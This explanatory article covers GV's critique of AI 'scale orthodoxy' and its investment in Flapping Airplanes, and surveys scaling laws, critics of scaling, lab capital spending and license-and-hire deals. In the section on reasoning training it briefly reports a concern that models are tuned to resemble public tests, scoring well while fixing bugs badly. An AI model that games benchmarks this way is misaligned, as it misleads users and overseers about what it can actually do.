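# GV's "scale orthodoxy" critique and its case for investing in Flapping Airplanes

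## The essay, the company and the terms

GV's *Better Wings*, a short essay from early 2026, explains why the venture capital firm invested in Flapping Airplanes, a new AI research company. GV writes that the major AI labs treat artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a machine that can do most intellectual work people can do, though definitions vary) as a sum: "more power and compute + more data = more intelligence". Compute is the calculation used to train or run a model, and the chips that supply it. GV calls this belief "scale orthodoxy" and argues that it is turning research into an arms race and startups into "licensing vehicles". By investing in Flapping Airplanes, GV is betting that the next large advance will come from a different approach rather than from a bigger cluster of chips.

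### GV and Alphabet

A venture capital firm buys shares in young companies, mostly with other people's money. Pension funds, university endowments and similar investors supply the money as limited partners, who share in the profits but do not choose the companies. GV's only limited partner is Alphabet, Google's parent company. The firm started in 2009 as Google Ventures with a commitment of $60 million. It now manages more than $10 billion and has about 400 active portfolio companies.

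GV calls itself "non-strategic", meaning that it invests for a financial return and does not pick companies to serve a parent's business plans. It says it invests independently of Alphabet and is free to back Alphabet's direct competitors. The essay criticizes scale orthodoxy, but GV's money comes from Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, one of the major AI labs, and has spent heavily on scale. The essay names no lab. The investment could be a sign of the independence GV claims, or Alphabet may be content to hold a small stake in an approach that competes with its own.

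### Flapping Airplanes

Brothers Ben and Asher Spector started the company with Aidan Smith in San Francisco in late 2025. Ben, who was 25 when the company announced its funding, had taken leave in September from a PhD at Stanford, where he worked under the computer scientist Chris Ré. Asher, a year older, had studied statistics at Harvard and recently finished a doctorate in the subject at Stanford. Smith, at 21, had spent three years at Neuralink, Elon Musk's brain-implant company, while a student at Georgia Tech. He is also a Thiel Fellow, one of the students whom the investor Peter Thiel's foundation pays to leave college and pursue their own projects.

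Investors knew Ben Spector through Prod, a student-run incubator (a program that helps people start companies), before he had a company to pitch to them. Startups that came through Prod include Cursor, which makes software for writing code with AI; Mercor, which recruits specialists to help train models; the chip designer Etched; and Decart, which works on AI-generated video. GV puts their combined value at more than $50 billion and calls Spector "the founder" of Prod. Other investors describe his role more cautiously. *Taking Flight*, the announcement by Index Ventures, another backer, credits him with co-founding and leading the incubator and with playing a meaningful role in shaping those companies early on. *Partnering With Flapping Airplanes*, by David Cahn, a partner at the venture firm Sequoia Capital, calls him "a founder". The $50 billion is decent evidence that Spector can spot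 and gather talented people, but it has little bearing on whether he and his colleagues can find a new way to train models.

They want to find a way to train AI systems on far less data. Today's systems learn from much of the internet, while a person sees "at most a few billion text tokens by adulthood" (a token is a word or a piece of one), according to startups.gallery's *Flapping Airplanes*, the company's entry in a startup directory. The founders take the human case as proof that better methods of learning exist. They also see a commercial use in fields where data is scarce, such as robotics and parts of science. TBPN Digest's *Flapping Airplanes raises $180M at $1.5B valuation to train human-level AI* (2026), a summary of an interview with Smith and Asher Spector, adds businesses that have too few records to adapt a model to their needs. But the founders told the interviewers that they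 were putting off customers and revenue because commercial work would draw effort away from the central problem.

The name comes from the same idea. AI researchers have long pointed to airplanes, which fly without flapping, as a reason not to copy the brain. Ben Spector compares current AI systems to Boeing 787s and says that building a bird would go too far. He wants something in between, a machine that borrows from biology where that helps. He thinks silicon chips and brain cells work under such different constraints that there is no reason to expect the best designs for each to look alike. Index also sees the name as a signal to prospective staff that the founders are willing to question assumptions.

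Those staff are mostly young. Kate Clark of the *Wall Street Journal* counted 11 employees in January, including an 18-year-old still in high school (reprinted in Low (2026), *Billion-Dollar AI Startups With No Products, No Revenues, Eager Investors*). The company looks for people who would otherwise have started a PhD or joined a quantitative trading firm, and it does not try to outbid the large labs for famous researchers. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, is an adviser, and Jeff Dean, chief scientist at Google DeepMind, has invested his own money. Clark calls the company a "neolab", a press term for startups that do AI research before they build products, and reports that researchers and investors put the number of neolabs in the dozens.

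### The seed round and the essay's date

On 28 January 2026 Flapping Airplanes announced that it had raised $180 million in a seed round, a startup's first main sale of shares to investors. Clark reported a valuation of $1.5 billion, which is the price of the whole company implied by the price of the new shares. Harvard Statistics' *Asher Spector Featured in the Wall Street Journal* (2026) repeats the figure, and both name GV, Sequoia, Index and Menlo Ventures as investors. If the $1.5 billion includes the new money, as such figures usually do, the investors together bought 12 percent of the company. If it does not, they bought a little under 11 percent. The company had no product or revenue, so they based the price on its team and idea. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B*, reports that it raised a further $1 billion in October at four times the January valuation.

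Some of the early backing may predate the announcement. GV writes of "initial funding rounds", in the plural, and Sequoia Capital says it became the company's partner in 2025.

One investor usually leads a round of this kind. The lead negotiates the share price and other terms with the founders, tends to buy the largest block of shares, and often takes a board seat. Other investors then join on the same terms. When two or more firms negotiate together, they co-lead. Firms care about the label because a lead has judged the price for itself, while a participant may have relied on the lead's judgment. Both GV and Index claim the label for this round.

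Venture firms often publish an essay alongside such an investment. A paragraph is enough to announce it, and the rest is meant to persuade particular readers, including possible employees and other founders. GV closes with an appeal to researchers "tired of incrementalism" to join the company, and Cahn closes with the company's recruiting address. Index Ventures recounts at length how its partners got to know the Spectors over several years of walks and events, and a student thinking of starting a company can learn from the story how Index treats people who have nothing to sell yet. Because the writers own shares that gain value if their argument is widely accepted, GV's account of the major labs needs support from people with less at stake.

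GV's essay is undated. Index published its post on 28 January 2026, and startups.gallery gives the same date for the round. GV's investment was public by then, since Clark's article, which Low reprinted that day, quotes GV's managing partner Dave Munichiello as an investor in the company. Some accounts say February, perhaps because they follow notices that came out late. On 13 February, for example, Harvard Statistics wrote that the *Journal* had mentioned Asher Spector "this month", although the article had been out for at least two weeks. The essay probably appeared on or near 28 January, but only early 2026 is certain.

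### How a language model learns

A language model is, in effect, a very large formula. It takes a stretch of text and returns, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that the token comes next. Tokens are the units of text the model processes, on average somewhat shorter than a word. The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, which are adjustable numbers. The largest models have hundreds of billions of parameters or more. Their initial values are random, so an untrained model's predictions are worthless.

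Pretraining, the first and most general stage of training, gives the parameters useful values. Engineers collect an enormous body of text and run a program that works through it passage by passage. At each point the program looks up the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next, and converts it into a penalty, the loss:

loss = −ln(probability of the actual next token)

The loss is 0.69 if the model gave the right token a 50 percent chance, and 4.6 if it gave it a 1 percent chance. The program then works out whether slightly increasing or decreasing each parameter would have reduced the loss, and shifts all of them a little in the better direction. This procedure is called gradient descent. Over trillions of tokens, these small shifts make the model good at predicting text, which requires a lot of grammar, many facts and some ability to reason.

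Pretraining loss, as researchers report it, is the average penalty per token for a model's predictions on text it did not see during training, so lower is better. A loss of 2 corresponds to guessing among about seven equally likely tokens (e² ≈ 7.4). After pretraining, developers train the model on examples of good answers and on tasks whose results a person or a program can grade. Much of what users notice in a finished product comes from this later training.

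The compute that pretraining takes depends on the size of the model and the amount of text. A common approximation is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the number of arithmetic operations, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Each parameter needs about two operations per token to make the prediction and about four more to work out the correction. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training text therefore needs about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. A single chip that performed a million billion operations per second would take some 190 years over it. Labs instead connect thousands of chips in a cluster and run them at once, which is why electric power appears in GV's sum next to compute and data. Parameters do not appear there, but they are present indirectly, since a larger model needs more compute for every token.

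Researchers have fitted formulas, called scaling laws, that predict pretraining loss from a model's parameter count and the amount of training data. GV's sum looks much like a scaling law with "intelligence" in place of loss. But loss measures how well a model predicts the next token, and the scaling laws don't predict how much a given fall in loss will improve a model's reasoning or usefulness. Someone could therefore accept the scaling laws and still reject the belief that GV describes.

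Data efficiency, which many researchers call sample efficiency, is how much a learner gains from a given amount of data. If one system needs 10 trillion tokens to reach a certain level of skill and another needs 10 billion, the second is a thousand times more data-efficient. Flapping Airplanes estimates that people are between 100,000 and 1,000,000 times more data-efficient than current models, as The Decoder reports in *Two startups want to replace how AI learns*. Asher Spector has set a more modest target of about a thousandfold gain. Either gain would be far larger than ordinary improvements, and the company expects to have to change the basic procedure to achieve it. According to The Decoder, it is considering new loss functions, meaning different penalties from the one above, and possibly a replacement for gradient descent.

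A model that needs less data is not necessarily cheaper to train or run. By the approximation above, a thousandfold cut in D would cut training compute a thousandfold only if N stayed the same and training still went through each token once. Smith doubts that N would stay the same. TBPN Digest reports that he told his interviewers data-efficient models might well be larger than today's and might not cost less to run, citing the human brain as a precedent. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for every token it reads or writes, regardless of how much text it was trained on, so a company could fully achieve its data-efficiency goals and still need a great many chips.

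## How scale became the leading approach, and who doubted it, 2019 to 2025

The belief that GV calls "scale orthodoxy" grew out of a 2019 essay and two sets of measurements, from 2020 and 2022. None of them contains GV's equation, and they came with conditions that GV leaves out. The man who wrote the essay later became a well-known critic of language models.

### "The Bitter Lesson"

Richard Sutton is a computer scientist who helped found reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards for success. In March 2019, he reviewed 70 years of AI research in *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) and argued that general methods able to use more and more computation had always ended up beating methods that built in researchers' own knowledge.

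The program that defeated the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 won by searching through huge numbers of moves, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode how people understand chess. Go programs succeeded the same way twenty years later, and also learned by playing against themselves. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat hand-written rules about words, sounds and the human vocal tract. Sutton's explanation is that the price of computation keeps falling exponentially, while researchers plan their projects as if it were fixed. Built-in knowledge helps during a single project but eventually stops helping and gets in the way.

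Sutton names search and learning as the two methods that keep improving with more computation. He does not mention language models or recommend collecting more human writing. He wants systems that "can discover like we can", rather than ones that contain what people have already discovered. His essay therefore gives limited support to the belief GV attacks, because Flapping Airplanes is looking for a better general method of learning, which would fit his lesson well. He also warns against designing machines around researchers' ideas of how minds work, and a company that borrows from biology runs that risk.

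Disagreement began at once. The roboticist Rodney Brooks (2019), in *A Better Lesson*, published a reply six days after Sutton's essay appeared.

### The first scaling laws

The measurements came the next year in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020). Most of the researchers were at OpenAI, including Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic. They trained many transformers, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models, with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, not counting parameters that only encode the vocabulary. They used 22 million to 23 billion tokens of text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and recorded each model's pretraining loss.

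Loss fell along a smooth curve called a power law. When a model had ample data and training time, its size alone predicted the loss:

L(N) = (N꜀ / N)^0.076

Here N is the number of parameters and N꜀ is a constant. Doubling N multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95, a reduction of about 5 percent. The exponent for data was 0.095, which gives about 6 percent per doubling. For compute, split optimally between model size and data, the exponent was 0.050, so ten times the compute lowered the loss by about 11 percent. The layout of the network made little difference by comparison. Changing the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 moved the loss by only a few percent.

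That last finding is the early result closest to GV's description, since it suggested that a transformer's size mattered much more than the details of its design. It also made large models easier to fund, because a lab could fit the curve to cheap training runs and estimate what an expensive one would achieve.

Kaplan and colleagues cautioned that power laws bring diminishing returns and that the trend must flatten eventually, because no model can predict language perfectly. They estimated that their own formulas would start to contradict one another at very roughly a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens. They were more definite about how to use more compute. Large models reached a given loss with fewer tokens than small ones, so they advised that a lab with ten times the compute should make its model about five times larger and use only about twice the data. "Big models may be more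 important than big data," they wrote. GPT-3, which OpenAI released later that year, had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Over the next two years, other developers built larger models and trained most of them on about the same amount of text.

### The Chinchilla correction

The advice on how to divide compute between model size and data turned out to be wrong. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), with 70 million to 16 billion parameters and 5 billion to 500 billion tokens of data. For each amount of compute, they looked for the combination of model size and data that gave the lowest loss, and they found that both should increase in equal proportion as compute grows.

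They traced part of the disagreement to the training schedule. During training, engineers gradually reduce the size of the adjustments to a model's parameters, and the model does best if this schedule ends when its data does. The OpenAI team had used one schedule for every run, so its measurements for shorter runs came from models still partway through the schedule, with higher losses than if the schedule had matched the run. The team had also worked mostly with much smaller models.

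DeepMind tested the new rule by training a model called Chinchilla with about as much compute as its earlier model Gopher. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters, compared with Gopher's 280 billion, but learned from 1.4 trillion tokens instead of 300 billion. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla answered 67.6 percent correctly and Gopher 60.0 percent. Chinchilla also beat a model with 530 billion parameters on most of the tests they shared, and its smaller size meant it needed less compute to run. Because the training compute was nearly equal, the gain over Gopher came almost entirely from a better understanding of how to use it.

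The team also fitted a formula to their results:

L = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28

with E = 1.69, A = 406.4 and B = 410.7. N and D are parameters and training tokens, as before. E is a floor, the loss that a perfect predictor would still have because text is partly unpredictable. The term with A is the penalty for having a model of limited size, and the term with B is the penalty for training it on limited data. Compute has no term of its own. It enters through the approximation C ≈ 6ND, so a lab spends it on a larger model, more tokens or both. GV's equation adds compute and data together as if they were separate ingredients, though data is already part of what compute pays for.

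Chinchilla's own figures show how the formula works. For 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens:

- size penalty: 406.4 / (7 × 10¹⁰)^0.34 ≈ 0.083
- data penalty: 410.7 / (1.4 × 10¹²)^0.28 ≈ 0.163
- loss: 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94
- compute: 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.4 × 10¹²) ≈ 5.9 × 10²³ operations

Doubling both parameters and tokens takes four times the compute. The size penalty falls to 0.066 and the data penalty to 0.134, which gives a loss of about 1.89. The probability that the model typically assigns to the right token (the geometric mean, e^−L) rises from 14.4 percent to 15.1 percent. Doubling both again would take sixteen times the original compute and lower the loss to about 1.85. Even an infinitely large model trained on the original 1.4 trillion tokens would only reach about 1.85, because the data penalty would remain.

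The exact numbers need a correction. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, a study from the research institute Epoch AI, recovered 240 of the DeepMind results from the positions and colors of the dots in a published chart. The formula fitted them poorly. DeepMind's paper had rounded the exponent for data from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflated the data penalty by around 13 percent. The program that did the fitting had also stopped before it found the best values, as the DeepMind researchers later confirmed. The new fit was

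L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

The two versions give these losses for the example:

| Parameters | Tokens | Operations | Loss, 2022 fit | Loss, 2024 fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²³ | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| 140 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 1.92 | 1.96 |
| 70 billion | 2.8 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 1.91 | 1.96 |
| 140 billion | 2.8 trillion | 2.4 × 10²⁴ | 1.89 | 1.94 |

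The main advice still holds, and the corrected formula supports it better than the original did. It gives about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio DeepMind used for Chinchilla, while the original implied about 70. But the corrected formula also puts the floor for the loss higher, which leaves less loss for scaling to remove. Chinchilla's loss is 0.25 above the floor in the 2022 fit and only 0.16 above it in the 2024 fit.

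### Loss and intelligence

Each scaling-law formula describes one kind of model trained on one kind of text. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, treats a scaling law as an empirical model that holds only near the conditions it was fitted to, because experiments under different conditions give different slopes.

Kaplan and colleagues wrote in 2020 that researchers still had to find out whether lower loss led to better performance on useful tasks. They compared the loss curve to economic growth, where a smooth total doesn't show which technologies are behind it. A small fall in loss could hide a large new ability or bring no improvement on a particular task. Chinchilla had a lower loss than Gopher on every collection of text in a standard set, including mathematics, but it scored 32 percent on MMLU's college mathematics questions, while Gopher scored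 37. The gap is small and the test short, but the result shows why nobody can infer a model's abilities directly from its loss.

### What OpenAI's chief executive wrote

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made the statement closest to GV's equation in *Three Observations*, a February 2025 blog post that is a reasonable example of scale orthodoxy. He wrote that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it". He listed these resources as chiefly training compute, data and inference compute, which is the compute a model uses when it answers. He wrote that developers could apparently spend "arbitrary amounts of money" and get steady, predictable gains, and he thought the technical road ahead looked fairly clear.

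But the relationship is logarithmic, so if ten times the resources add one unit of intelligence, the next unit takes a hundred times the original resources and the one after that a thousand times. Altman justified the expense by arguing that the value of intelligence to society rises so steeply that even a linear gain is worth exponentially growing investment.

Altman also went further than the measurements when he cited the scaling laws in support. Those laws describe loss, and he offered no unit for intelligence. In the Chinchilla formula, each fourfold increase in compute lowers the loss by less than the one before, while Altman's logarithm implies that each increase adds the same amount of intelligence. Both can hold only if smaller and smaller falls in loss keep producing equal gains in intelligence, which may be true but does not follow from the formula.

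Altman also saw sources of progress beyond hardware and data. His second observation was that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every year. As an example, he gave the price per token, which fell about 150-fold between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024. Bigger clusters alone could hardly have cut the price that much so quickly. GV's claim that the labs see AGI as "strictly" an economic equation is therefore too strong even for Altman, though the equation fairly describes where he expected most of the gains to come from.

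### How much came from new methods

Researchers measure a better training method by the factor by which it reduces the compute needed to reach the same loss. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that new methods had cut the compute needed for language models about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Developers increased training compute about ten-million-fold over roughly the same period. On a logarithmic scale, new methods accounted for a little under two-fifths of the combined growth, and extra compute accounted for the rest.

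In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which methods had produced the 22,000-fold gain. The team, most of them at MIT, took a small modern transformer, reversed its improvements one at a time, and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most of the improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Their effects also overlapped. Multiplying the separate savings, including the one from replacing older networks called LSTMs with transformers, predicted a 21.7-fold total saving, but the actual total was 7.9-fold.

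The team then compared transformers and LSTMs at several sizes, up to 29 million parameters. The transformer's advantage grew with scale. It needed about one-eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach a fairly easy loss target, and one twenty-ninth to reach a harder one. Extending the trend to 2023 compute budgets gave a 352-fold saving. The team estimated that switching from OpenAI's rule for dividing compute between model size and training data to Chinchilla's rule gave a further 3.7-fold saving, and that the other improvements together gave about 2.6-fold. Multiplied together, these give a total saving of roughly 3,360-fold. On a logarithmic scale, the transformer and the Chinchilla rule account for 88 percent of that total, and both save more as compute grows.

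The 352 figure is a long extrapolation from tiny models, and a small error in the LSTM's slope would change it considerably. The gap between 3,360 and 22,000 could come from better selection of training data or many small improvements that the team did not test. The older estimate may also have been too high, as another researcher has argued.

If the result is roughly right, it partly supports GV's argument, because most of the progress came from one new architecture and one correction to the scaling rule, with little from the steady refinement that GV calls "optimizing the status quo". Gundlach and colleagues suggest that future progress may depend on finding fundamentally new architectures. But the result also weakens GV's argument, because the transformer's advantage was modest at small scale. The researchers estimate that a decade of new methods made training perhaps 20 times more efficient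 at about 10¹⁶ operations, so developers with large budgets benefited far more than those with small ones. A new method could even do worse than the old one in small tests and overtake it only on a large cluster, so a young company might wrongly discard it.

### Three critics in the autumn of 2025

Between September and November 2025, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed three prominent researchers who doubted that scaling up the current approach would be enough to reach general intelligence. Sutton came first. Patel remarked that people had used "The Bitter Lesson" to justify scaling up language models, and in the interview, *Richard Sutton*, he pressed Sutton on whether such models were an example of it.

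Sutton called it an interesting question. He said language models use massive computation but are also a way of putting in large amounts of human knowledge, and they may reach the limits of the available text. He expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, just as search overtook hand-coded chess knowledge. His deeper objection was that a language model learns what a person would say in a situation but does not act, see what happens and change its behavior in response. In his view it also has no goal, so nothing in its training makes one response right and another wrong.

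Patel answered that developers could start with a language model and then train it by reinforcement learning, which does provide a goal. Models trained this way had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton replied that mathematics is closer to calculation and planning, whereas a system has to learn about the physical world by observing it. He granted that starting from human knowledge need not be a mistake in principle, but said it always had been in practice, because researchers became attached to that knowledge and lost to people with more scalable methods. His evidence is historical, and one could object that earlier hand-coded systems could not learn from new data at all, while language models can. He has since co-founded Oak Lab, a company that builds agents to learn continuously from experience, according to Sequoia's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*.

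Andrej Karpathy, now an adviser to Flapping Airplanes, spoke to Patel in October. Fortune (2025) reported his view that AGI was at least a decade away and that many companies were exaggerating the abilities of their agents, models that carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision. In passages that the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his blog, Karpathy said that developers were building "ghosts or spirits" rather than animals, because models acquire their abilities by imitating what people have put on the internet, while evolution shaped the abilities of animals. He thought developers should make the models somewhat more animal-like over time. He had also found coding agents unhelpful on a project of his own, though they improved a great deal in 2026.

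Karpathy criticized existing methods without proposing to abandon them, and his ten-year forecast is compatible with steady progress along the current path. Sequoia nevertheless cites his interview and Sutton's in its own case for Flapping Airplanes.

Ilya Sutskever's version of the critique is the closest to GV's. When Patel interviewed him as OpenAI's chief scientist, Patel headed one segment "New ideas are overrated". By November 2025 Sutskever was running his own research company, Safe Superintelligence. In a new conversation that Patel published as *Ilya Sutskever*, he divided recent history into an age of research from 2012 to 2020 and an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025. He said companies liked scaling because it was a low-risk investment. More compute and data would reliably give a better model, while money spent on research might produce nothing. So everyone began to do the same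 thing, and the field now had "more companies than ideas by quite a bit". A hundred times more scale would make a difference, but he did not believe it would transform everything, so the field was going back to research, "just with big computers". He thought the most basic problem was that models are much worse than people at generalizing, or applying what they have learned to new situations.

Patel asked how a smaller company could tell which of its ideas was the next transformer. Sutskever replied that major ideas had needed little compute at first. AlexNet, the image-recognition network whose success in 2012 set off the modern neural-network boom, ran on two graphics chips, and no experiment in the original transformer paper used more than 64. Patel objected that the transformer became standard only after people had tested it with more and more compute, and Sutskever agreed. Their exchange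 fits what Gundlach's team found. A small group may well invent a better method, but it will probably need a large cluster, either its own or someone else's, to prove it.

Sutskever had a financial interest in the argument, since his company had raised $3 billion to do research that differed from the large labs', but he had also helped build the approach he was criticizing. He made the criticism about two months before GV announced its investment, which GV calls an "anti-consensus bet". By then, some of the best-known people in the field had been making much the same argument to a large audience.

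### Reasoning training and the reply to the critics

The main evidence against the critics was that the labs kept making progress, partly by changing what they scaled. In reasoning training, developers give a pretrained model difficult mathematics or programming problems and let it write out many steps. They grade the final answer and use the grade to make the steps behind good answers more likely. This is reinforcement learning on top of a language model, the combination Patel had defended to Sutton. In an estimate cited by Gundlach and colleagues, Anson Ho and Arden Berg found that moving from conventional to reasoning models helps about as much as using ten times more pretraining compute. But reasoning models cost much more to run because they write so much before they answer.

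Sutskever accepted a good part of this. He told Patel that Google seemed to have found a way to get more out of pretraining for its Gemini models, and that labs were reportedly now spending more compute on reinforcement learning than on pretraining. He based both points on Twitter posts. He doubted that the gains were as broad as the test scores suggested. He said developers may choose training problems that resemble the public tests. A model could then do very well on the tests but, when asked to fix a bug, introduce a second bug and then bring back the first.

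The large labs were also spending heavily on research. Patel mentioned public estimates that companies like OpenAI were spending $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments, not counting the cost of serving users. Sutskever did not dispute the figure, but he answered that the large labs had to divide their research compute among many projects, so their advantage over a company like his was smaller than it looked. That much spending is hard to reconcile with GV's description of labs that have stopped questioning their methods, although most of the money may still go to small variations on one approach.

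Reasoning training is hard to assign to either side. It began as a change of method, and Sutskever thought OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, had probably not needed an exceptional amount of compute. Once the method worked, the labs scaled it up. Sutskever was reluctant to call even that scaling, and said it was better to ask whether a lab had found the most productive use for its compute.

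## The spending race and the licensing deals, 2023 to 2025

GV blames scale orthodoxy for an arms race and for "licensing vehicles", but gives no example of either. The spending in that race is easy to document, but the remark about startups is harder to check because it could describe two different kinds of company.

### Capital spending

Capital spending is money spent on things a company will use for years. For the largest AI companies, these are now mostly data centers, chips and power equipment. Alphabet spent $32.3 billion in 2023. It spent $52.5 billion in 2024 and $91.4 billion in 2025, according to Fortune (2026). It plans to spend about $200 billion in 2026, roughly six times the 2023 figure.

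*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), a quarterly tally on Fitzgerald's blog, compares the four biggest spenders' plans for 2026 as they stood in January and in October. The figures are in billions of dollars, and Microsoft's January figure is Fitzgerald's estimate.

| Company | Plan in January 2026 | Plan in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 175–185 | 195–205 |
| Microsoft | 140 or more | 170 |
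| Meta | 115–135 | 135–145 |
| Total | 640 or more | 720–740 |

The four companies spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Fitzgerald calculates that this was 84 percent of what they spent in all of 2024, which implies that they spent about $250 billion that year. Their plans for 2026 are nearly three times the 2024 total. Microsoft lowered its plan by $5 billion in October, but only because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity.

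Alphabet's capital spending in the third quarter was $51.4 billion, or 121 percent of the cash from its operations, according to Rijo (2026) in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*. The company sold $12.4 billion of stock and $28.7 billion of notes during the quarter. It also has $1.08 trillion in commitments, some running past 2031, according to Rijo (2026) in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*.

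GV's complaint is about research, but much of this hardware is used for other purposes. Epoch AI estimates that Alphabet and Meta own roughly a third of the world's AI compute, but they divide it among their AI labs, cloud customers and other internal uses. The labs may get less than half. Meta told investors in January that the 2026 increase would support its core business as well as its superintelligence lab.

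OpenAI owned little AI compute in 2024 and paid cloud companies for most of what it used, so part of its demand appears in other companies' capital spending. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's compute commitments for 2026 at about $50 billion, roughly triple its 2025 budget. SpaceX, which also develops AI models, rents some of its data center capacity to Anthropic and Google. The arms race comparison describes well enough how each company keeps raising its spending, although rivals in an arms race do not usually supply each other.

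### Experiments, secrecy and hiring

The labs use most of their research compute for work other than the final training runs that produce finished models, which suggests they don't believe that only scale matters. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, and projected about $9 billion for 2025. Most of the 2024 money paid for experiments and other research. GPT-5, released in 2025, took less compute in its final training run than its predecessor GPT-4.5, although the total including experiments was probably higher.

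Epoch AI found that final training runs were also a small share of research compute spending at two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. It explains OpenAI's pattern by saying that a company at the frontier faces many plausible research directions and has to pay to find out which ones work. These spending estimates probably overstate the experiments' share of the computation actually performed, because experiments tend to leave chips idle more than long final runs do.

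GV has a stronger case if its complaint is that competition has made research more secretive. OpenAI published GPT-3's parameter count and the size of its training set in 2020, and DeepMind published the whole Chinchilla formula in 2022. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it left the model's size, training compute, data and training method out of the technical report, citing competition and safety. In 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had begun holding back some papers on generative AI for six months. A small company that wants to test a new method against the best existing one now has to guess many of the existing method's details.

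But this secrecy is hard to reconcile with scale orthodoxy. A lab that thought power, compute and data were all it needed would have little reason to hide its methods or to pay enormous sums for particular researchers, yet the labs do both. Meta warned in October 2025 that employee pay, especially for AI staff, would be the second-largest cause of its cost growth in 2026, according to The Republic's *Meta shares slide after company projects higher expenses for 2026*. Sequoia complains of a fashion for hiring "brand name" AI talent "at any price". Both practices suggest that the labs think their rivals' researchers have valuable ideas and want to protect their own. A company that found a far more data-efficient way to train models would have the same incentive to keep it secret.

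### Two meanings of "licensing vehicle"

GV could mean startups that have become shells, left with little more than a license agreement after a giant licensed their technology and hired their founders. GV could also mean startups that pay to use a large lab's model rather than build their own. The essay's closing appeal to researchers tired of "merely fine-tuning the giants" fits this second meaning, since fine-tuning means training an existing model further for a narrower job.

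GV does not choose between the two. Some of the shells ended badly, but several companies that build on other people's models have done extremely well.

### How a license-and-hire deal works

In an ordinary takeover, the buyer pays the shareholders and gets the whole company. A license-and-hire deal divides the transaction into parts:

1. The large company pays the startup for a license to its technology, usually a non-exclusive one, so the startup can still use the technology and license it to others.
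2. The founders and selected researchers resign and sign employment contracts with the large company.
3. The startup uses the license money to pay its investors, and often its employees, for their shares. The founders receive money for their own shares as well as whatever their new employer pays them.
4. The people left behind run the startup under a new chief executive, with any money that remains.

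Futurism puts Google's August 2024 deal with Character.AI, which made chatbots that imitate celebrities and fictional characters, at $2.7 billion. Investors had put $150 million into the company in 2023, at a valuation of $1 billion. *Google Gets Character.AI Co-Founders*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives the payment to investors as $88 a share, about two and a half times the 2023 price. At $88 a share, the 2023 investors would have received about $375 million, and all the shares together would come to about $2.5 billion. This is consistent with Futurism's figure and would leave roughly $200 million for the company itself.

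About 30 of the company's roughly 130 employees went to Google with the founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas. Eulerpool, a financial data site, reports that those who stayed got a one-time payment and a stake in the reorganized company. That stake is worth something only if the business can recover from losing its best-known researchers.

The structure can also let a deal avoid merger review. US law requires companies to notify the government before they buy large amounts of shares or assets, and to wait while officials review the purchase. Hiring people doesn't count as such a purchase, and lawyers generally treat a non-exclusive license as outside the rule because the startup keeps the technology. OODA Loop (2024) relays a report that the two companies in one such deal considered an outright acquisition but concluded that regulators were unlikely to allow it.

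But regulators can still review a deal that avoids advance notice. Lazzaro (2024) notes in *Big AI thins out the competition as startups quit the race* that the Federal Trade Commission looked into Amazon's 2024 agreement with Adept, a startup building AI agents. In Britain, the Competition and Markets Authority decided that Microsoft's deal with the chatbot maker Inflection counted as a merger, then cleared it because it saw no serious threat to competition.

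### Four deals, two of them Google's

PYMNTS's *Character.AI Explores Sale or New Funding Amid Rising Costs* counted at least six such deals between early 2024 and summer 2025. The table compares the license fees in three of them, and in a much larger deal from December 2025, with each startup's last valuation by investors. The ratios are rough because a license fee is not the price of a company.

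| Startup and buyer | Date | Reported payment | Last valuation | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection and Microsoft | March 2024 | $0.65 billion | $4 billion | 0.16 |
| Character.AI and Google | August 2024 | $2.7 billion | $1 billion | 2.7 |
| Windsurf and Google | July 2025 | $2.4 billion | $1.25 billion | 1.9 |
| Groq and Nvidia | December 2025 | $20 billion | $6.9 billion | 2.9 |

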